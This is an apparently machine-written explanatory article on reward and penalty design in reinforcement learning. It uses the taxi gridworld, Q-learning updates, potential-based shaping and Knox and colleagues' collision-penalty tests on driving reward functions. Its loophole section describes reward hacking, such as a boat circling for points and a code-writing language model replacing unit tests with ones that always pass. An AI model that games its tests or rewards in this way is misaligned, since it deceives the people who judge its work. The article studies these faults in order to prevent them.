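# Setting Rewards and Penalties in Reinforcement Learning, and Judging Agents by Them

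## What do rewards and penalties tell a learning agent to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest running total of numbers called rewards. The program is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment, which usually includes the motors and sensors of a robot that the program steers. The agent receives a reward after every action. The reward is positive for a result the designer wants and negative, a penalty, for one the designer doesn't want. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards the actions that bring larger totals. Researchers have trained game players, walking robots, simulated cars and language models this way.

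The designer chooses the sizes of the rewards and penalties, and those sizes determine which behaviour counts as best. Someone who wants a car to arrive quickly without hitting anything has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as one collision, because both count toward the same total. After training, people have to judge whether the agent behaves well. They often count its penalties or calculate its average reward per action, but both figures are harder to interpret than they seem.

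### A taxi on a small grid

Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a paper whose journal version dates from 2000, used a simulated taxi as a test problem. A version of it now belongs to Gymnasium, a free software library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and the library's documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, gives the rules. Four squares of a 5 by 5 grid are marked stops: Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. A passenger waits at one stop and wants to go to another. The taxi starts on a random square, and a few walls force it into detours. It has six actions, four for driving one square in each direction, one for picking up and one for dropping off. The reward function, which is the rule that gives a number for each step, has three entries:

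- +20 for dropping the passenger at the right stop
- −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off
- −1 for any other action, including a move into a wall, which leaves the taxi where it was

The documentation does not define "illegal". In Docs.rs' *gmgn 0.4.3*, an independent copy of the task in the programming language Rust, a pick-up is illegal unless the passenger is waiting on the taxi's square, and a drop-off is illegal if the taxi is empty or on an unmarked square.

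The taxi's situation consists of its square, the passenger's location (one of the four stops, or on board) and the destination. That makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 combinations, of which 400 can occur while a trip is under way. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. With six actions available in each of the 400 situations, there are 6⁴⁰⁰ possible policies, a number with more than 300 digits, even if the taxi always makes the same choice in the same situation. That is too many to try them all, so a learning algorithm has to search.

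An episode is one run of the task. It ends when the taxi delivers the passenger or, if the usual time limit is on, after 200 actions. A trajectory is the complete record of an episode's situations, actions and outcomes. In one example, the taxi starts at Blue, and a passenger at Yellow wants to go to Red. A wall blocks the way west from Blue, so the taxi drives two squares north, three west and two south, picks the passenger up, drives four squares north and drops the passenger off. This trajectory has 13 actions.

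### The return of a trip

The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Take a delivery that needs T actions, P of them illegal. The final drop-off earns 20, the illegal actions cost 10 each, and the remaining T − 1 − P actions cost 1 each:

return = 20 − 10P − (T − 1 − P) = 21 − 9P − T

The trip from Blue via Yellow to Red takes 13 actions, none of them illegal, so its return is 21 − 13 = 8. An illegal action raises both P and T by one, which lowers the return by 10. The highest possible return on this map is 15, which a taxi can get when it starts on the passenger's square and carries the passenger between Red and Yellow, the two closest stops. If an episode reaches the 200-action limit without a delivery, its return is −200 − 9P, or −2,000 if the taxi attempts only illegal pick-ups.

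Small differences in the rules change these figures. Dietterich's original task gave the final drop-off the −1 as well as the +20, so the same 13 actions would return 7. This lowers the return of every completed trip by one point, so their ranking doesn't change.

The formula counts a reward at full value no matter when it arrives. Many designers instead multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The +20 at the end of the 13-action trip comes twelve steps after the first reward, so with a factor of 0.9 it counts for 20 × 0.9¹², or about 5.6. Late penalties shrink in the same way. Discounting is most useful in continuing tasks, where the agent never stops acting and a plain sum could grow without limit. A factor of 1 is enough for the taxi because its trips end.

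### Ranking policies by expected return

A single trip is a poor measure of a policy, because the starting state is random and the results of moves may be too. In the optional rain setting of Gymnasium's taxi environment, a move goes as intended only 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other, so the same policy can produce many different trajectories. The important quantity for learning is the expected return, which is the average of the returns from all possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

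*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines the score of a policy π as J(π) = E[G(τ)], where G(τ) is the return of trajectory τ and the expectation is over trajectories produced by following π. This score ranks all policies, and learning is a search for one near the top. A different reward function will usually produce a different ranking, and so a different result of training. Knox and colleagues point out that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises, so a better algorithm does not make up for a poor reward function.

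A policy that sometimes incurs a penalty can rank above one that never does, because policies are ranked by expected return. Suppose that the taxi's camera sometimes misjudges whether the taxi has reached the passenger. A careful policy takes two extra actions to check, always needs 13 actions and never errs, so its expected return is 8. A hasty policy skips the check and, in nine trips out of ten, finishes in 11 actions, for a return of 10. In the tenth, it makes one illegal pick-up attempt and needs 12 actions, for a return of 21 − 9 − 12 = 0. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so it ranks above the careful policy.

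This order depends only on the rewards and penalties. In the Rust copy of the taxi, dropping the passenger at a marked stop that is not their destination is legal. It carries the ordinary penalty of 1, and the passenger waits there until the taxi picks them up again. (A comment at the head of the file says that any drop-off ends the episode, but the code does not do this, and the agent trains on the code.) If the taxi puts the passenger out at Yellow straight after boarding, picks them up again and then drives to Red, the trip has 15 actions, all legal, and returns 6. If it instead makes one pointless pick-up attempt on an empty square, which bothers nobody, the trip returns 21 − 9 − 14 = −2. A passenger would surely prefer the second trip, but the reward function does not include the passenger's annoyance, so that annoyance has no influence on what the taxi learns.

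### How a penalty lowers the value of an action

Q-learning, the algorithm that most introductions apply to the taxi, shows how the numbers reach the policy. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each action in each situation. An entry is an estimate of the return still to come if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step the algorithm corrects the entry it has just used:

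new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (reward + γ × best entry in the next situation)

Here γ is the discount factor and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

In this example, the taxi is again at Blue, 13 actions from a delivery, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The table already holds the correct value for driving north, 8, but the entry for "pick up" is still at its starting value of 0. The agent tries a pick-up. No passenger is there, so the reward is −10, and the taxi has not moved, so the best entry in the next situation is still 8. The new entry for "pick up" is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10 + 8) = −1. A second attempt lowers it to −1.5 and a third to −1.75. With further attempts it approaches −2, the return of a trip that starts with one illegal action and has no mistakes after that.

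If the agent had instead driven west into the wall, with a penalty of 1, the same update would have raised an entry of 0 to 3.5, and later updates would have brought it toward 7. Once the entries have settled, driving north has a value of 8, hitting the wall 7 and the illegal pick-up −2, so a taxi that picks the highest entry drives north. The penalty affects this choice only through the comparison between entries. Dietterich cites proofs that such a table converges on the true values for a given reward function if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proofs don't address whether the designer chose the right reward function.

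### A penalty is a price

A penalty of −10 for an illegal drop-off does not ban the drop-off, because other rewards can outweigh it. Dietterich describes the usual approach as an "economic" view of agents, in which goals of achievement ("land this airplane") and goals of prevention ("don't crash into any other airplanes") both become amounts in one total.

A penalty deters an agent from an action only if it outweighs what the agent gains by taking it. This is hard to see in the taxi task as it stands, because an illegal action leaves the taxi and the passenger where they were, so any penalty makes it a pure loss. Suppose a new rule let the taxi break through a wall for a penalty of 10 instead of the usual 1. From the square just west of Blue, with the passenger waiting at Blue, the legal route round the wall takes five moves and brings a total penalty of 5, so the best policy drives round.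 If the penalty for breaking through were only 4, the best policy would break through on every such trip. It would also do so with the penalty at 10 if the wall were long enough that the detour took 12 moves, whereas a real prohibition would hold for a detour of any length.

The same arithmetic applies to the hasty taxi with the poor camera. If the penalty for an illegal pick-up is c, its expected return is 10 − c/10, against 8 for the careful policy. The hasty policy has the higher return when c is below 20. Above 20, the careful policy does better because the expected penalty outweighs the benefit of the time saved, and the agent can learn either policy without any notion that an illegal pick-up is wrong.

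A designer may well want an agent to accept a penalty in exchange for a larger reward. Most people would let a driver brake hard, even if it is uncomfortable, when the car would otherwise not arrive at all. But if a designer wants the agent never to do something and sets a penalty of −10 for it, the agent will still do it whenever that gains enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

### What the agent trains on and what people judge it by

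Rewards are used to train the agent, but people also use numbers to judge it afterwards, and discussions of penalties often confuse the two uses. LearnDataSci's taxi tutorial, *Reinforcement Q-Learning from Scratch in Python with OpenAI Gym*, begins by saying that the cab should take the passenger to the right place, do so as quickly as possible, and look after the passenger's safety and the traffic rules. Its rewards cover only the destination and the time. They could hardly cover safety or traffic, since the tutorial assumes that the cab is the only vehicle in the car park. A high return is therefore good evidence that the cab delivers passengers promptly, but not that it drives safely. Knox and colleagues list this among the common faults of reward functions. If a reward function omits a wanted outcome, it scores the agent the same whether or not that outcome occurs.

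LearnDataSci evaluates its agent over 100 episodes by penalties per episode, actions per trip and average reward per move. The agent doesn't use these measures to update its table. During evaluation it always takes the action with the highest entry in the table, but during training it sometimes takes a random action to find out what follows, and some of those actions incur penalties. A penalty count from the training log therefore reflects both what the agent has learned and its random exploration.

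The two uses differ more when designers add reward shaping, extra reward that helps the agent learn but does not measure a wanted outcome. For example, designers could give the taxi a point for every square it moves towards the passenger. An untrained taxi could learn from these points long before its first delivery, but passengers don't care about them, and a total that includes them overstates how well the taxi does its job. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers define the true reward separately from any shaping and report both returns. They add that, where possible, people should evaluate the trained policy mainly by its return from the true reward.

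That advice is sound for shaping, but an evaluation that uses only the numbers that trained the agent cannot reveal a fault in those numbers. The taxi that drops its passenger at Yellow and then picks them up again gets a 6 in training and would get the same 6 in the evaluation. Only someone who counts unwanted stops or watches a few trips will notice. Adding the missing outcome to the reward function then makes the two measures agree again. It is less clear how to tell in general whether one set of numbers serves people better than another. In 2021 Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure this for driving. As far as they could tell from anecdote, the common practice was to train a policy, watch how it behaved and consider what in the numbers might have caused any unwanted behavior.

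## Which changes to the rewards change what the agent does?

Designers often adjust the rewards when a trained agent misbehaves. An adjustment of any size leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if it moves every policy's expected return in the same way. Otherwise, even a change of one point per step can reverse the ranking.

### Multiplying and adding

If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, every expected return grows by that factor and the ranking stays the same. The hasty taxi with the poor camera had an expected return of 9 and the careful one 8. Doubling all the rewards and penalties makes these 18 and 16. If the designer doubles only the penalty for an illegal pick-up, the hasty policy loses its lead. A penalty of 10 therefore means nothing by itself, and only its ratio to the other rewards counts. (Multiplying by a negative number turns the ranking upside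 down.)

Adding a constant to every reward increases the return of a T-step run by T times that constant. The taxi's return for a trip of T steps without illegal actions was 21 − T. The table shows the effect of adding 1 or 2 to every reward.

| Added to each step | Reward for an ordinary move | 13-action delivery | 20-action delivery | 200 legal moves, no delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 8 | 1 | −200 |
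| 1 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 34 | 41 | 200 |

If 1 is added to the reward at each step, the taxi has no reason to hurry. If 2 is added, the taxi gets the most reward by driving around and leaving the passenger at the kerb.

Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the condition for safely adding a constant to every reward: all possible trajectories from each state must have the same length. Tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, and so do continuing tasks, which never end. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra point per step adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to the return of every policy in a continuing task. Tasks that end at a goal or a failure usually don't meet the condition.

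### When a crash is the cheapest way out

In many simulations a crash ends the episode, which also ends the step penalties. Suppose an agent is 100 steps from a goal with a reward of +20, and each step has a penalty of 1. Reaching the goal gives a return of −100 + 20 = −80. If the penalty for a crash is 50, crashing immediately gives a return of −50. That is 30 points better, so a good learning algorithm will learn to crash.

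This comes from the update rule for the taxi's table. After a crash there is no next situation, so the algorithm adds 0 to the reward instead of the best next entry. When everything ahead is negative, 0 is higher than what the algorithm would add if the taxi kept driving.

The same rewards produce sensible behaviour close to the goal. At 70 steps away, continuing and crashing both return −50, and from anywhere closer, continuing returns more. A designer who tests the agent only on short trips would therefore miss the problem. In general, if n steps remain, each step carries a penalty of s and the goal is worth G, continuing is better only if the crash penalty exceeds ns − G, so a penalty large enough on one map may be too small on a bigger one.

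There are several ways to repair the example, and they don't all have the same side effects:

- A crash penalty above 80 makes going on the better choice at 100 steps, but at 200 steps the penalty would have to exceed 180.
- Halving the step cost raises the return from going on to −30, and the agent then has less reason to hurry.
- Adding 1 to every step makes going on worth +20 and the crash −49, but it removes the reason to hurry altogether.
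- If the simulation puts the car back on the road after a crash with the 100 steps still to drive, crashing first returns −130.

A time limit can also give the agent a way to escape penalties. If the program treats the cut-off as the end of the task, the agent learns that penalties stop there. Knox advises designers to set the future value to zero only when the task has really ended, and to keep the estimated future return when the run was merely cut off.

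### Late penalties and clipped penalties

The discount factor, γ, can change the best policy even if no reward changes. In an example from Knox, the agent chooses between a loop that gives a reward of 1 immediately and one that gives a reward of 2 a step later. The delayed reward is worth 2γ, so the agent should wait only if γ is above 0.5.

The effect is much larger over longer delays. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 that falls 600 steps ahead counts for 100 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24. Knox notes that simulated driving often uses steps of a tenth of a second, which makes 600 steps one minute. If a car gains one point by ignoring a warning now and incurs the penalty a minute later, ignoring the warning has the higher return. The penalty would have to exceed about 416 to reverse this. With a discount factor of 0.999, the original penalty would count for about 55, which is more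 than enough to outweigh the point gained.

Discounting can also change whether the agent prefers crashing or going on. It shrinks step penalties far in the future too, so a long trip looks less bad. In the 100-step example, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the return from going on from −80 to about −56, still worse than the crash at −50. A factor of 0.98 raises it to about −41, so a change of only 0.01 in the discount factor determines whether the car prefers to crash.

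Many designers think of the discount factor as part of the algorithm and not of the task. Knox distinguishes the factor that defines the return by which people rank policies from the one that keeps learning stable, which is usually 0.99 or lower in work with neural networks. He recommends no discounting in the definition of a task that ends. That is good advice for stating the objective, but an algorithm that still trains with 0.99 will give little weight to late harm. A designer can at least calculate how quickly the weight on later rewards falls. At ten steps a second, a reward falls to a tenth of its value after about 2 seconds with a factor of 0.9, 23 seconds with 0.99 and nearly 4 minutes with 0.999.

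Clipping can change what the agent does by changing the relative sizes of rewards. Very large rewards cause very large corrections in a neural network, so some algorithms limit every reward to a fixed range, often −1 to +1, before learning from it. Knox gives the example of a reward function with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. Clipping changes the collision penalty to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving. A car that arrives on 60% of its trips and collides on the other 40% would then have an expected return of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is higher than the 0 it would get for staying parked. With the original rewards, its expected return is about −400,000.

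For the taxi, clipping turns +20 into +1 and −10 into −1, so an illegal pick-up carries the same penalty as an ordinary move. The careful policy, which takes 13 actions, then returns −11, and the hasty one returns −9.1 on average. Raising the penalty for an illegal pick-up to 30 would normally make the careful policy better, but it has no effect here because the algorithm clips that penalty to 1 too. Dividing every reward by a million would keep the ranking, but the reward for arriving would be so small that a network might hardly learn from it.

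### Loopholes

A loophole is a way to collect reward without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers call exploiting one "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Knox and colleagues think these terms are unfair to the agent, because it has correctly optimised a flawed measure.

The simplest way to exploit a reward for progress is to move in a loop. Suppose an agent on a grid gets +1 for every move towards a goal in the north-east and 0 for every other move. Each lap around a block of four squares includes two moves towards the goal and two away from it, so it earns 2 points. An agent ten moves from the goal gets 10 points for going straight there, which ends the episode. It can get the same 10 points from five laps, then keep circling to earn more.

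Subtracting 1 from every reward closes this loophole. A move towards the goal then earns 0 and any other move earns −1, so a lap earns −2 and the direct route earns 0. The same kind of shift ruined the taxi's behaviour, but it helps here because it makes long runs less attractive. Knox still counts the new version as misaligned, because it measures wrong moves rather than the time to the goal. It also fails if someone moves the goal or if the designer is mistaken about which moves lead there. Walls make that mistake easy. From Blue, the taxi's best first move is north, even though the passenger at Yellow is due west. With a reward of −1 per step until the goal, the designer doesn't need to know which moves lead there.

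In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on each lap.

The best-known case is a racing boat that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a game in which most people would try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats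 and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score reflected success in the race. Anyone who read only the scores would have ranked this agent above people who finished.

Multiplying two reward terms can also create a loophole, because two negative values give a positive reward. Isaac Sim's *Exploring the RL problem*, part of the robot simulator's current tutorial, trains a small wheeled robot called Jetbot to drive in a commanded direction. An obvious reward is forward speed plus a term for how well the robot's heading matches the command, but the robot can then earn reward for either one without the other. The tutorial therefore multiplies them instead. The robots then trained faster, but they learned to drive in reverse whenever the command pointed behind them. A robot that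 faces away from the target has an alignment of −1, and its forward speed is negative when it reverses, so it earns the same reward as if it had turned round and driven forwards. The tutorial notes that this may even be desirable for Jetbot. It would be less desirable for a robot with its only camera at the front, and the designer could prevent it by replacing negative alignments with zero.

The forum post *Reward Function Design* discusses a similar case, in which a language model that writes code is rewarded for passing unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. The model can earn that reward by writing correct code or by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

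Many loopholes come from rewarding a means to the goal. A football robot needs to reach the ball before it can score, so its designer may reward it for touching the ball. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) use this example to warn that the rewards for touches can add up to more than the reward for a goal. If a touch is worth 0.1 and a goal 1, eleven touches are worth more than a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which mixing means and ends even slightly in the reward function leads to very poor performance on the true reward function. This shows that a small error can be enough to cause poor performance, but a constructed example can't show how often that happens.

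Milder loopholes are harder to spot. Knox and colleagues cite a racing car whose reward encouraged it to stay near the centre of the track, which kept it from taking the best line through bends. To test for such loopholes, they suggest taking a trajectory that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, there is probably a loophole.

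Designers can reward outcomes without also rewarding the behavior that leads to them. highway-env's *Rewards*, the documentation of a driving simulator, explains that its reward functions don't directly reward keeping a safe distance from the car in front. That car could brake at any time, so keeping a distance should be the best policy anyway. But the agent has to experience enough sudden braking to learn this, and designers often add hints because learning from outcomes alone is slow.

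### Shaping that preserves the best policies

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward shaping that gives such hints without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every situation s. A higher potential marks a more promising situation. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

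γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the added reward equals the change in potential. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses the same amount if it returns.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, seminar slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) works through a small version of the bicycle problem. Four positions lie in a row. Each move between them loses 1 point, and the last move, from the fourth position to the goal, earns 100. Riding straight from the far end to the goal earns 97 in total. If the designer adds 3 points for each forward move between positions, the direct ride earns 106, but moving forward and back now earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this without limit. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row instead, a forward move still earns 2, but a move back loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2 points, as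 it did under the original rewards.

The reason this works for every route, and not only for this one, is that the extra rewards cancel when they are added up. For a run of three steps through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). If the run ends at s₃ and the potential there is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return from that start, good or bad, shifts by the same amount. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy under the shaped rewards is therefore nearly optimal under the original ones.

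The discount factor in the formula is easy to forget. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the reward. A step from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 earns 3, and the step back brings a discounted penalty of 3 × 0.99 = 2.97. The agent gains 0.03 from the round trip, so it can again collect reward by going back and forth. With the correct formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), both amounts are 2.97 and cancel.

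A common shortcut, rewarding the agent for the level of the potential at every step, causes more trouble. Potential-based shaping rewards only an improvement, a contrast that *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws for a robot's tracking reward. A taxi that earned points at every step for being close to the passenger's destination could do well by waiting nearby instead of finishing the trip.

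The guarantee has conditions, and Knox says that people often overlook them:

- The potential has to be a fixed function of the situation in the basic version of the theorem, although later work extends it to potentials that change over time.
- Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end, and the potential there must be 0 for the sum to reduce to −Φ(s₀).
- Comparisons must use the same distribution of starting situations. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that for runs without an end, shaping is certain to preserve the order of expected returns only under this condition.
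- The original proof assumes that the agent can store a separate value for each situation, as the taxi's table does. A neural network may settle on different policies with and without shaping, even though the best policy is the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy come out best in some environment. A designer who knows more about how the environment works can sometimes make other changes safely. On a one-way road, for example, the bicycle could not go back to collect its 3 points again, so the faulty hint would be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result by working out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

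The choice of potential affects how quickly the agent learns. An ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each situation. For the taxi at Blue, 13 actions from a delivery, that is 8, and after the correct move north it is 9. The shaped reward for this move is −1 + 9 − 8 = 0, while a bump into the wall gets −1 and an illegal pick-up −10. The agent can then tell immediately how much return each action loses compared with the best one. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate, such as one based on the distance to the goal, can still help. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose table starts with the potentials makes the same updates as an agent that starts without them and receives the shaping rewards. Potential-based shaping therefore in effect gives the agent a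 better first guess, which experience can correct.

This kind of shaping therefore can't repair a bad objective. In the earlier example, the agent is 100 steps from its goal. If the potential is minus the number of steps remaining, and 0 at every end, including a crash, shaping adds 100 to both returns. Going on then returns +20 and crashing returns +50, so crashing is still 30 points better. If the designer instead leaves the potential at −100 when the agent crashes on the spot, the crash gets no bonus and returns −50, and going on becomes the better choice. The choice changes because the shaping term now hides an extra crash penalty of 100.

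## How large should the penalty for a collision be?

In the 100-step example, a crash penalty above 80 stopped the agent from crashing on purpose. A car that tries to reach its destination will still crash occasionally, and the penalty determines how often it can do so before staying parked would yield more reward than driving. Knox and colleagues built two tests on this idea. Both require only the reward function, a few imagined trips and some arithmetic, so a designer can apply them before training.

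### A parked car or a crash halfway

The first test compares two trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Outside exceptional circumstances, nobody would choose the crash, so staying parked should have the higher return.

Knox gives a toy case in which a car earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and then crashes, for −1. Its return is +3, which is higher than the 0 a parked car gets. Any penalty above 4 would put the two in the right order, but a longer trip would need a larger penalty because the car would earn more for progress before crashing.

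A reward function that fails this test won't necessarily train a car to crash. In the toy case, a crash also ends the trip, so the car loses the four points it would have earned on the second half. A car that can finish safely earns 8 points, so the rewards still encourage learning to do so. The fault matters when the car can't finish safely, for example on sheet ice, because driving four steps and then crashing still earns more than staying at home.

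### The indifference point

Drivers usually choose between parking and a trip that will probably go well, not between parking and a certain crash. Suppose a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. These numbers pass the first test. But a policy that arrives on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than parking, even though few people would ride in a car that crashes that often.

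The second test looks for the probability of success, p, at which driving and parking come out equal:

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

G is the return, as before, and p is called the indifference point. Utility theory, the mathematics of rational choice under risk, assumes as an axiom that such a p exists for any three outcomes ranked from worst to best. With returns of 0, 10 and −50, the equation becomes 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. A policy therefore ranks above parking if it arrives on more than five out of six trips.

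A probability per trip is hard to compare with anything people know about driving, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, here 5. The 0.5 is the half trip the car completes before crashing. If trips are 10 km long, the car drives 5.5 × 10 = 55 km per collision.

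A designer will usually want to go the other way, from a required distance to a penalty. If D is the distance the car should cover per collision and L the trip length, solving the two equations for the crash gives

G(crash) = G(idle) − (D/L − 0.5) × (G(success) − G(idle))

The table gives the return that a crashed drive must have when success is worth 10 and parking 0.

| Required distance per collision | Crash return, 10 km trips | Crash return, 1 km trips |
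|---|---|---|
| 55 km | −50 | −545 |
| 2,000 km | −1,995 | −19,995 |
| 100,000 km | −99,995 | −999,995 |

Short trips need the larger penalty because each of them still earns 10, which gives the car ten times as much reward per kilometre. If success paid 1 point per kilometre instead, a standard of 100,000 km would need a crash return of about −100,000 at either length. As a rule of thumb, the penalty should be the reward for a kilometre multiplied by the number of kilometres the car must drive per collision. (If the car earns progress points before it crashes, the penalty has to cancel those as well, but at this scale they hardly matter.)

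A trained car that can avoid collisions while giving up little reward will crash much less often than the indifference point, so that point does not predict its crash rate. The penalty also determines how much delay the car should accept for a given gain in safety. If a crash has a return of −99,995, slowing down in a way that loses 1 point is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about 1 in 100,000. If a crash has a return of −50, the same delay is worthwhile only when it lowers the chance by more than 1 in 60.

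### Nine published reward functions

Knox and colleagues applied both tests to published research. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers. Nine of the ten allow the calculation, but in the tenth a collision appears to be impossible. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the survey, first posted in April 2021, describes the practice of those years.

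Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempted from real-world standards. They made no calculations for the remaining papers but expected a similar proportion to fail.

The calculations show that a collision penalty can be tiny compared with the other rewards. The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The car recovers that by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Even with a further 2 points off for leaving its lane, a crash halfway along a 1 km route returns 501. CIRL, a driving agent from 2018, lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but it also received its speed in km/h as reward every tenth of a second,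 so at 60 km/h it recovered the 100 points in less than 0.2 seconds. Its crash halfway returns 16,900. A planner from 2020 fails partly for a different reason, which is that it loses points whenever it is below its desired speed. A parked car ends up with about −3,711, compared with +175 for the crash.

The two that passed were for short, slow trips. In the first, from 2018, a car had to cross an intersection. It received −0.01 for every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre path, 4 seconds for a crossing and a limit of 20 seconds. Success then returns 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1, so p is about 0.83. That converts to 0.11 km per collision, which means driving ranks above staying put unless the car hits something more often than once every 110 metres.

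The step cost contributes to this result because it penalizes waiting. At intersections with a blocked view, the same task had a limit of 60 seconds. If a crossing still took 4 seconds there, waiting would return −3 and the break-even distance would fall to about 47 metres. Crossing would then be worth more than waiting even at a higher collision rate, in the setting where the driver can see less.

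The other paper to pass was LeTS-Drive (2019), which drove through crowds. Its collision penalty was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so it grew with speed. At the average speed of about 1.35 m/s, a drive that ends in a collision has a return of roughly −2,342. The appendix gives −515.71, but this is apparently a mistake, because only −2,342 fits the indifference point of 0.9617 given there. On 40-metre trips, that indifference point works out to 1.02 km per collision, the strictest standard of the nine.

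For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a collision rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They multiplied that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37, an estimate of how much being over the legal alcohol limit raises the risk. None of the nine reward functions required a lower collision rate than this for driving to score higher than staying parked. Under LeTS-Drive's rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as these drivers and still score higher.

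By that ratio, the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. A sober teenager would drive 37 times as far, which is on the order of 100,000 km. American law allows the sober teenager to drive but not the drunk one, so these distances give very rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. If each 10 km trip is worth 10 points, the crash return should therefore be somewhere between −2,000 and −100,000.

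The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor collisions, several trip lengths are assumptions, and Knox and colleagues left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But these problems don't come close to explaining a factor of 2,000. A fairer defence of the papers is that their cars drove mostly in simulators, where collisions hurt nobody, and that the researchers mainly wanted the cars to learn to move.

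### A planner from 2025

The same motive appears in later work. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner, the part of a self-driving system that decides where to steer and how fast to go. Most earlier planners added up many separate rewards, such as those for speed and position. Theirs has one main reward, the percentage of the route completed, so a full route earns 100 points. Lesser faults such as speeding reduce the points earned while they last. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point.

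Under the first test, a car that crashes halfway gets a return of 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car gets 0. Crashing gives a higher return than staying parked once the car has covered more than 1% of the route. If success is worth 100 on a 1 km route, a standard of 100,000 km per collision would require a crash return of about −10 million.

Most of the deterrent against collisions comes from losing the points for the rest of the route. A crash after 10% of the route leaves the car 91 points short of a perfect trip, but one after 99% leaves it only 2 points short. This is undesirable because it gives a pedestrian near the destination much less protection than one near the start.

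Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that its best possible trajectory, a full route without infractions, is also the best one on their benchmark. That is sensible, but it determines only which trajectory ranks first. Knox and colleagues' tests concern the order of imperfect trips, which are the trips cars actually make. The planner scored 64 out of 100 on the benchmark. The benchmark doesn't guarantee a sensible order for imperfect trips either. It multiplies route completion by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, so a parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes halfway normally scores more.

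Still, the new planner drove more safely than Roach, the older planner that Jaeger and colleagues retrained for comparison. The new planner hit other vehicles about a seventh as often, and Roach scored only 22. So a reward function can fail the first test, which shows what happens when the car can stay put, and still produce the better driver, at least in a simulator where the car has to drive.

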